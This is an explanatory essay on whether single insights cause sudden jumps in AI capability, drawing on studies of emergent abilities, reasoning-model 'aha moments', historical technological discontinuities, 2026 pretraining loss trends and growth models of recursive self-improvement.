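*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring creates many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten steps and gets credit only if all ten are right. If each step is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

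| Chance that each step is right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 9.7 | 74% |

A marker who gave credit for each step would see steady progress down the table, while one who marked only whole answers would see almost nothing at first and then a steep rise. A small test hides even more of the early progress, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real steps aren't independent, but the formula matched the published curves quite well.

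"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. In GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a smooth improvement when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. Under the original strict marking, a test with many more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives full marks if the model rates the correct option as the most likely and nothing otherwise. The paper also reports producing new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a suitably harsh score.

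Wei and colleagues had considered the objection a year earlier and thought it incomplete, partly because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no chain of steps to get right. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a quantity rising smoothly with scale will seem to jump if the test records only whether it has passed a certain level.

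*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offered a stronger reply. It compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On two large multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve only once prediction error fell below a certain level, even under the smooth scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time.

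Chance also affects whether improvement looks sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many copies of the same model, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many model sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one good and one bad at adding numbers longer than those in training. Someone who trained only one model of each size might see a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on which group each model fell into.

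By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* could conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since some also appear in continuous scores and in the network's internal workings. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real internal change. Prediction has improved somewhat. One method trains small models further on the task and measures how much sooner the ability appears. It can then forecast whether models trained with up to four times as much compute will have the ability.

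The scoring critique can easily be taken too far, because all-or-nothing marking is sometimes appropriate. A bridge design with nine correct calculations out of ten is not 90% useful. The effect of all-or-nothing marking also grows with the length of the task. For a project with 100 steps that must all succeed, success rates of 97%, 99% and 99.9% per step give overall success rates of 5%, 37% and 90%. An AI could therefore go from nearly useless to dependable at long pieces of research through ordinary gains in reliability, without any insight. This supports Yudkowsky's point that smooth technical progress can have abrupt effects, but it gives no reason to expect the progress itself to jump.

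### "Aha moments" in reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning before answering show the behavior that most resembles human insight. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without showing it examples of good reasoning. Its average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through training, the model stopped in the middle of an algebra problem, wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here", and began to re-examine its steps.

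The report presents this as a distinct change in how the model reasoned, marked by a sudden increase in the word "wait", but its data are less dramatic. The frequency of ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "check", rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. "Wait" spiked after about step 8,000 of 10,400, but at step 8,200 the staff doubled the maximum length of an answer. The report gives this as the reason that performance and answer length jumped at that step. The higher limit may also explain some of the extra "waits".

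The reflective behaviour was also present before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to the model that DeepSeek had started from. It already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues also found that the training method divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. Each fragment of a 10,000-fragment wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-fragment one, so the method favours longer wrong answers. An increase in answer length is therefore weak evidence of deeper thought. In *Logic-RL* (2025), a similar experiment with logic puzzles, reflective behaviour was present by step 10 of training and became more common without any sudden jump.

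These moments don't necessarily improve answers. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), over 90% of the reflections in long reasoning texts leave the first answer unchanged, and models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million reasoning texts, mostly from small models they had trained. The models changed their approach midway in only about 6% of the texts, and the rate did not grow with training. On mathematics, the smallest model was right 14% of the time when it changed approach and 33% when it didn't.

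That comparison is partly unfair, because models may change approach more often on problems they are failing to solve. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. Even then, models may change approach because an attempt is already going badly. The detection method also relied on phrases such as "wait", so it would have missed changes made without them.

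Prompted reconsideration worked better. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran the smallest model again with an added instruction to reconsider, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32% to 41%. It corrected about 51,000 wrong answers and made about 23,500 right ones wrong. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed findings. It proposes that the model benefits from putting its uncertainty into words, which gives it new information to work from after a mistake. On this account, the word "wait" is an unreliable sign that the model has done so.

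The newest test's results are more favourable to these moments. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. Solving these puzzles often requires reinterpreting a clue, so they test for such moments better than routine mathematics does. *AhaPro* compared each model's first answer with its final one, which avoids comparing easy problems with hard ones. Every model improved, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved most, from 4.5% to 15.9% on the puzzles where a comparison was possible.

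Depending on the model, between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations found during reasoning had no influence on what followed. The share was highest for ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro, at 653 of 1,084. Models often noticed that a clue conflicted with their answer but then failed to make any useful revision. A confident "aha" does not guarantee a correct answer in models or in people. Current models do sometimes find a better idea partway through a problem, but the gain is modest and usually limited to that problem.

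### From one task to general ability

A jump on one task is weak evidence of greater general ability unless the new skill is useful for many other tasks. Modular addition isn't such a skill. Induction heads are useful for a great deal of text, but even their appearance was barely visible in the models' overall error. Training greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematics and programming, but according to DeepSeek's report, its performance in broader areas such as writing remained limited. The company added further stages of training to produce a more generally useful model.

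Reinforcement learning lets a model's good ideas last, because when a change of approach leads to a correct answer, the training makes similar changes more likely in future. The process can also be fast. R1-Zero's whole improvement took about 198 hours on 512 chips, but it happened over thousands of small adjustments. DeepSeek's staff, not the model, chose the problems, wrote the rules for rewards and decided when to allow longer answers.

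The same is true of grokking, where the researchers chose the task, the examples and the weight decay. A jump in training would be self-improvement only if the system used its new ability to change how it or its successor trains, and knowing how to add modulo 113 does not help it do that.

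## Whether single discoveries have caused jumps in technology and AI

If the insight claim is right, a single idea can lift a whole technology, not just one network, well above its earlier trend. AI has a short history, so much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from older technologies.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has made an unusually broad search for jumps in technology. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 100 and has been rising by 2 a year. If next year's record is 150 instead of the expected 102, the extra 48 equals 24 years of progress. A moderate jump equals more than 10 years and a large one more than 100, as Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* explains. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports results for 37 technological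 trends. Ten events caused large jumps that did not depend much on the method of measurement, and another five caused similarly robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years.

One of the ten was the discovery in 1987 of a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at 93 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record temperature for such conduction had risen slowly, from 4 kelvin in 1911 to 23 in 1973. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reached about 35 kelvin with a copper-based ceramic, an unlikely candidate because most ceramics hardly conduct electricity. Other researchers tried related ceramics, and within about a year the record had passed 90. At the 1911–1973 rate, the rise from 35 to 93 kelvin would have taken well over a century.

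This example fits the insight claim well, since one surprising result opened up a new class of materials and large gains soon followed. But a better superconductor doesn't help anyone find the next one, so there was no self-improvement loop. The ceramics were also brittle and hard to make into wire, which held back their practical use for decades.

The first nuclear weapons, also among the ten, were a much bigger jump. The best chemical explosives were less than twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki was over 4,000 times as powerful. The insight came well before the jump. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and building a bomb took more than six years and about $2 billion. A third event on the list, the launch of the steamship Great Eastern in 1858, needed no comparable discovery. The ship was several times larger than any before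 it, mainly because its builders decided to make one that big.

The researchers found ten events in 37 trends, but they did not pick the trends at random. AI Impacts (2015) explains that it chose trends likely to contain large jumps, so the result is at most a loose upper bound for similar technologies. According to Discover, the project had offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. *A prior for technological discontinuities* explains that a technology entered the study because somebody thought it might have jumped, and stayed in only if a quick look supported the idea. The essay's own rough count found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those survived closer study, the figure would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and the essay suggests that even this may be too high.

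Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them very hard to find in a field as fast-moving as AI. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, ten years of progress is a 59,000-fold gain. AI Impacts would not count even a tenfold reduction in training compute, which equals about two years of progress. A discovery could therefore matter enormously to AI developers without being a discontinuity by the standards used for ships and explosives.

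### Where AI's gains in efficiency came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study from the FutureTech lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggests that a few ideas produced most of AI's gains in efficiency, whereas developers credit many small changes. An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. The MIT researchers removed modern innovations from small models to see how much each one helped, and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared whole designs at different scales.

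In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, described a comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM, an older network that reads text one fragment at a time. To match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, an LSTM would have needed 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, it would have needed 26 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times.

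Most of that total comes from two innovations, the Transformer and a 2022 finding about how to divide compute between model size and training text. The finding is known as Chinchilla, after the model that demonstrated it. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. The other innovations in the study added little, and their benefit did not grow with scale.

An idea whose benefit grows with compute can keep producing progress for years after its discovery. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On the MIT trend, that growth would nearly double the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM every year, even without new ideas. Someone looking only at the yearly gains might attribute them to a steady series of discoveries.

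The evidence for this is weak at the scales that matter most. The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ operations, and those on LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷, so the figure for 10²³ extends the trend by at least five powers of ten. Nobody knows whether the trend holds that far. Even if it does, it explains only a 2.23-fold improvement a year. Epoch AI's best guess for the total is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

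Better data probably explains part of the difference. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, and if efficiency had grown tenfold each year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Over that period, developers went from training on raw web pages to training on carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at particular tasks. They also train small models to imitate larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability for 3% of its training compute (not counting the compute that went into the original). Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than ideas that need scale. Improving data takes a lot of labour, and AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on it.

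These results give some support to the claim that single insights can drive large advances, because two ideas seem to have mattered far more than the rest. They give less support to the claim that the benefit comes at once. The Transformer was introduced in 2017, but most of its measured advantage came later, as developers spent more on compute.

### An insight found while compute is fixed

New chips and data centres take years to build, so a very fast round of self-improvement would have to use roughly the compute that already exists. The benefit of any idea found during that time would depend on how well it works at that scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. In the example, the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and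 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A measurement taken after years of growth in compute would show a gain of 4 times, but the gain would have been 1.1 times if compute had stayed at the lower level.

Davidson thinks this makes only a small difference to the chance of an intelligence explosion, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Even a one-year gap might not matter much. In another invented example, a company uses 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the company records a gain of about 3.3 times. With compute held at the 2025 level, the new methods might still be 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones, which would leave most of the gain after the correction. It is unknown whether real corrections are this small, and Davidson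 asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

Even with fixed compute, developers would have far more than they had in 2017, so an idea that helps only at large scale could improve the very next training run a lot. But such an idea would be hard to recognise. In Davidson's first example, a researcher who tried the idea on a small model would see an improvement of 10% and might drop it. Testing it at full scale would use up much of the scarce compute.

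A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows that progress can continue when the task stays small and fixed, though in this contest it came mostly from many small gains. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. This was a 31-fold improvement, but the average record cut the time by only about 4%. At least one idea from the contest, a training procedure called Muon, later helped to train much larger models.

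### Reasoning models as a candidate

Training reasoning models with reinforcement learning is the best recent candidate for a single idea that caused a jump in AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined. On those three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

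OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a measure of general capability, and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, roughly twice the earlier rate. At the old rate, the 11 months between the two releases would have brought six or seven points, so the extra 15 or so were equal to about two years of earlier progress. This gain is substantial but far below even AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and it also took a lot of engineering and compute.

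The same idea, large-scale reinforcement learning, may have caused a second acceleration when Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong argues this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later speed-up to help from AI coding agents, but nobody gave that explanation for the earlier one, when agents were much weaker, and neither company has sped up twice. The data are sparse, and coding agents could still account for part of the change.

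### Two mathematical discoveries made with AI

The ideas behind the Transformer and reasoning models came mainly from people. In 2026, AI systems made important discoveries of their own in mathematics and computer science. Two of them show that surprise, depth and practical gain are different things.

By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns sets of polynomial formulas that turn each point in a space into another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or shrink the space around a point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, another set of polynomial formulas can always reverse the process. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

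One can check such a counterexample with algebra alone, by multiplying out the determinant to confirm that it is constant and then showing that the formulas send two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The result was unexpected, and it refutes every statement that would have implied the conjecture. But unlike an insight, a counterexample doesn't by itself make a range of other problems easier to solve. The method that produced it might do so if it also works on other problems.

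The other discovery concerns two basic problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Well-known methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

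This result has wider theoretical consequences than the counterexample. Researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems cannot be solved much faster, and those arguments have now all lost their basis. In practice the result changes almost nothing, because the exponents fall only from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2% of the steps, and the extra work in a more complicated method could easily exceed that saving. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Later work may lower the exponents further.

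Both results are good evidence that an AI can have an idea experts did not expect, which the scenario requires. Neither made AI cheaper to train. Ideas are also easier to test in mathematics than in AI research. Mathematicians can check a proof or a counterexample without building anything, but a developer has to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works at scale.

### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining

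Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A major insight about how to train language models would probably improve it, so pretraining records are a natural place to look for one. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers should use this kind of pretraining measurement to compare models and set shared safety standards.

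The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that one calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of a text that actually came next, then averaging the results. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right fragment a 50% chance would score 0.69. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right fragment.

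*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, covers 13 models. It fits one straight line to the period before February 2026 and another to the period after. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

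The change in 2026 is measured against an unusually slow period, so part of it was the end of a long stagnation. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, more than three years of improvement on the first line. OpenAI's pretraining hardly advanced after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

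Another LessWrong writer, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't require a great discovery. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Then, around March 2026, it had a new model, codenamed Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, the company fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used compute it hadn't been able to use well before. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is right, but thinks others should have to be more convincing to replace it.

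Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes the company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the curves aren't directly comparable. Still, if much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up, we would expect a smaller change at Anthropic, which had not stagnated.

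A single idea could still have played a part. If one fault had been holding up OpenAI's pretraining, fixing it would have let two years of other improvements take effect at once, much as Bostrom imagined for the last missing piece of an AI. OpenAI's graph can't settle this because it plots loss against time, not against training compute as Raschka would like. If the newer models lay on the old compute curve, extra compute would explain the drop. If they lay below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or better data, and finding out whether one idea or many made the difference would take expensive ablations on large models. AI may also have helped with the research, but Pachocki gives 2027 as the earliest date for an avalanche of pretraining advances like the recent one in mathematics.

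There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into fragments, which could distort comparisons. A test on code might also make recent models look better than they are, because they train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 models with downloadable weights and found that scores on code and ordinary web text were closely correlated, which makes this last concern less serious.

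The sharp drop in loss has no clear counterpart in tests of the finished models' abilities. Techkoll notes that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break at that time. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that using them better can raise test scores without changing the loss. In Ivanov's results, capability among models with the same loss still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best models of that kind improved. A jump in pretraining loss therefore does not necessarily bring an equal jump in ability.

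A year earlier, El Louadi (2025) had used the absence of any such break to argue against the intelligence explosion. *Humanity in the Age of AI* presented a graph in which loss falls smoothly from 2012 to 2025, and concluded that progress depended entirely on how much compute people chose to supply. But El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in training compute and a standard formula for how loss falls as compute rises, not from measured losses. Such a line is smooth whatever happens to real models, so it could not have shown OpenAI's long stagnation or a sudden drop like the one that followed. The break in 2026 shows that real loss curves can bend sharply, but it doesn't show that AI was improving itself, since a backlog of ordinary research could produce the same bend.

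## What one insight does to a loop of self-improvement

If a single insight had caused the 2026 bend in OpenAI's loss curve, and the improved AI had then helped build its successor, later progress would have depended on how much each improvement sped up the search for the next. Simple growth models make this dependence precise, and in them two insights that look equally large can have very different consequences.

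### Three kinds of growth

The pace of a self-improvement loop depends mostly on how the speed of progress changes when the AI becomes twice as good. Each doubling requires twice as much improvement as the last, since getting from 1 to 2 takes one unit and getting from 2 to 4 takes two. If the speed also doubles, the second doubling takes as long as the first. If the speed rises by less, the second takes longer, and if it rises by more, the second takes less time.

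In the growth equation introduced earlier, dA/dt = kA^p, the exponent p determines how the speed of growth changes as A increases. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, which is 1.41 when p is 0.5, 2 when p is 1 and 2.83 when p is 1.5. If k is 1 and A starts at 1, the first three doublings take 0.83, 1.17 and 1.66 arbitrary units of time when p is 0.5. When p is 1, they take 0.69 each. When p is 1.5, they take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29, and A becomes infinite at time 2.

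*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls growth with an exponent above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration, because it continues even if nobody adds more researchers or compute. It describes growth with an exponent below 1 as "fizzling out", but only the percentage growth rate falls. With p at 0.5, A still reaches 36 by time 10 and 2,601 by time 100.

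A curve that reaches infinity at a particular date can fit the past well and still predict the future wrongly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

### A higher level or a higher speed

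An insight could change the growth of A in five ways. It could raise A once, raise k, raise p, lift a ceiling that would otherwise stop growth, or shorten the generation time (the time one trip round the loop takes).

The simplest change is a one-off rise in A. If A measures efficiency, an idea that halved the compute needed for a given performance would double A and might do nothing else. An idea that doubled k would instead make an AI of any given ability improve twice as fast. The table compares the two changes, each made at the start.

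| | p = 0.5: A at time 10 | p = 1: A at time 10 | p = 1.5: time at which A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insight | 36 | 22,026 | 2 |
| A doubled | 41.1 | 44,053 | 1.41 |
| k doubled | 121 | 485 million | 1 |

Doubling A saves only the time that the first doubling would have taken, because from A = 2 onwards the AI follows the same path it would have followed anyway. With p at 0.5, this head start is 0.83 units, and it matters less as percentage growth slows. The improved AI is 14% ahead at time 10 and less than 2% ahead at time 100. With p at 1, A stays at twice what it would otherwise have been. With p at 1.5, A reaches infinity 0.59 units sooner.

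Doubling k makes the AI follow its old path at twice the speed. With p at 0.5, for example, it reaches at time 10 the level it would otherwise have reached at time 20. But this doesn't change the kind of growth either. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives that when p is above 1, A becomes infinite at time A₀^(1−p)/(k(p − 1)), so a higher A₀ or k makes this happen sooner. When p is 1 or less, A never becomes infinite in finite time, whatever A₀ and k are.

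A higher k could still be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of ordinary AI progress every year, even though the shape of the curve would not change.

### A higher exponent or a higher ceiling

An insight that raises p may look unimpressive at first. Suppose an AI starts at A = 1 with p = 0.5 and reaches A = 4 at time 2. An insight then raises p to 1.5, while k falls just enough to leave the speed at that moment unchanged, which isolates the effect of the exponent.

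| Time | A without the insight | A with the insight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 64 |
| 6 | 16 | infinite |

At time 3 the insight has brought a gain of only 14%. A different insight that doubled A at time 2 would have attracted far more attention. But p would have stayed at 0.5, so A would have reached only about 23 by time 6.

Raising a ceiling can go unnoticed for even longer. In the simplest version that Ord considers, a braking term makes exponential growth level off at a ceiling K. With k and the starting value of A both at 1, raising K from 1,000 to 10,000 changes A by less than 2% at time 3. By time 10, A is about 6,900 with the higher ceiling and 960 with the lower one. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of the available training data and of neural networks as a method. If Byrnes is right that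 a much better way of learning remains undiscovered, finding it would lift the last of these, but an AI far below its present ceiling would gain almost nothing from that at first.

### What sets the exponent

Many recent models derive p from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only 52%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of A takes 1.32 times as long as the one before.

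With human researchers, progress therefore slows unless the workforce keeps growing. AI researchers are different, because a more efficient AI can do more work on the same computers. If C is the compute devoted to research and A is the efficiency with which the AI uses it, then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, so this is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β or, since β is positive, when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

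With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 1.52 times as fast. But ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling takes 1.32 times as much work. The next doubling therefore takes 1.32/1.52, or 87%, as long as the last. If β were 0.8, r would be 0.75 and p would be 0.8, and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

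*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that when r is 1, doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, and when r is 2, it quadruples efficiency. If r is above 1, doubling the AI workforce eventually more than doubles A, which more than doubles the workforce again. Estimates of r for AI research fall on both sides of 1.

In the derivation, some insights change k and others change p. A tool that made every AI researcher twice as productive would double δ, and therefore k. To change p, an insight must change λ or β. It might raise λ by showing how a million AI researchers could work together without repeating each other's experiments, or lower β by opening a field where good ideas stay easy to find.

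Holding compute fixed is a simplification. If better AI earns money that buys more chips, or helps to design better ones, C rises along with A and strengthens the loop. For instance, if C grew in proportion to the square root of A, p would become 1 + 1.5λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, p would rise from 0.8 to 1.1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. However, chips take a long time to make, so feedback through chips is slower than feedback through software alone.

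### Insights that strengthen the loop only for a while

Real research is unlikely to keep the same exponent forever. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, doubts in particular that λ can stay constant when the number of AI researchers explodes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), he gives the example of a robot factory trying to raise its own productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it within ten minutes, because people have to find, make and test each improvement, usually over several rounds. Jones's equation, by contrast, allows arbitrarily fast progress with enough researchers.

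Trammell adds another variable, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion is still possible but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate once and the acceleration then stops.

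Replacing human researchers with AI could itself greatly increase the number that can usefully work together, since copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share their code and records. But once the workforce grows past that new limit, its members get in each other's way again. To keep λ high, the loop would need a series of insights about teamwork rather than just one.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call a "growth spurt", when AI is good at improving only part of a system. By Amdahl's law, if training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Low-level code that already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, for example, can improve by at most a factor of two. During a growth spurt, progress could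 speed up just as it would at the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Insights that arrive at random

The growth equation also treats progress as smooth, although ideas come one at a time and at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues built a version in which each idea multiplies A by some amount and ideas come more often, on average, as A rises. In this version, A is certain to become infinite at some point if r is above 1, and never does if r is 1 or less. This holds for ideas of any size, as long as their sizes are independent of one another and every idea is an improvement. Even a tenfold insight therefore cannot cause an explosion in this model unless the loop would have exploded without it.

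Large ideas make the explosion date much less predictable. With p at 1.39, as in Li and colleagues' example, their formula implies that the standard deviation of the date is about 10% of the average wait if each idea improves A by 5%, 37% if each doubles A, and 65% if each multiplies it by ten. Lucky and unlucky waits mostly cancel out when ideas are small, but when progress depends on a few big ones, a long wait for the first can delay everything that follows.

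### Why an infinite point needs ever shorter steps

All these equations with an infinite point assume that each gain is immediately available to help with the next. Ord corrected this assumption in August 2026. In practice, the loop moves in steps that take time, because a company has to develop, train and deploy a better model before that model can help to build another.

In the smooth equation, with p = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of 1, A becomes infinite at time 1. If A instead gains A² at the end of each unit of time, it is only 2 at time 1, then reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million by time 5. This growth is far faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period and each step adds a finite amount.

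Fermi's reactor shows how much generation time alone can matter. According to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), about 0.6% of the neutrons came from the later breakdown of fission products rather than from the splitting itself. The chain reaction needed these late neutrons to sustain itself, so it could grow only as fast as they appeared, doubling every two minutes. If the neutrons from the splitting itself had been enough to give the same multiplication factor of 1.0006 per generation, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. By analogy, an insight that let an AI improve itself through software alone, without waiting for new chips, could greatly speed up the loop even if each improvement were no larger than before.

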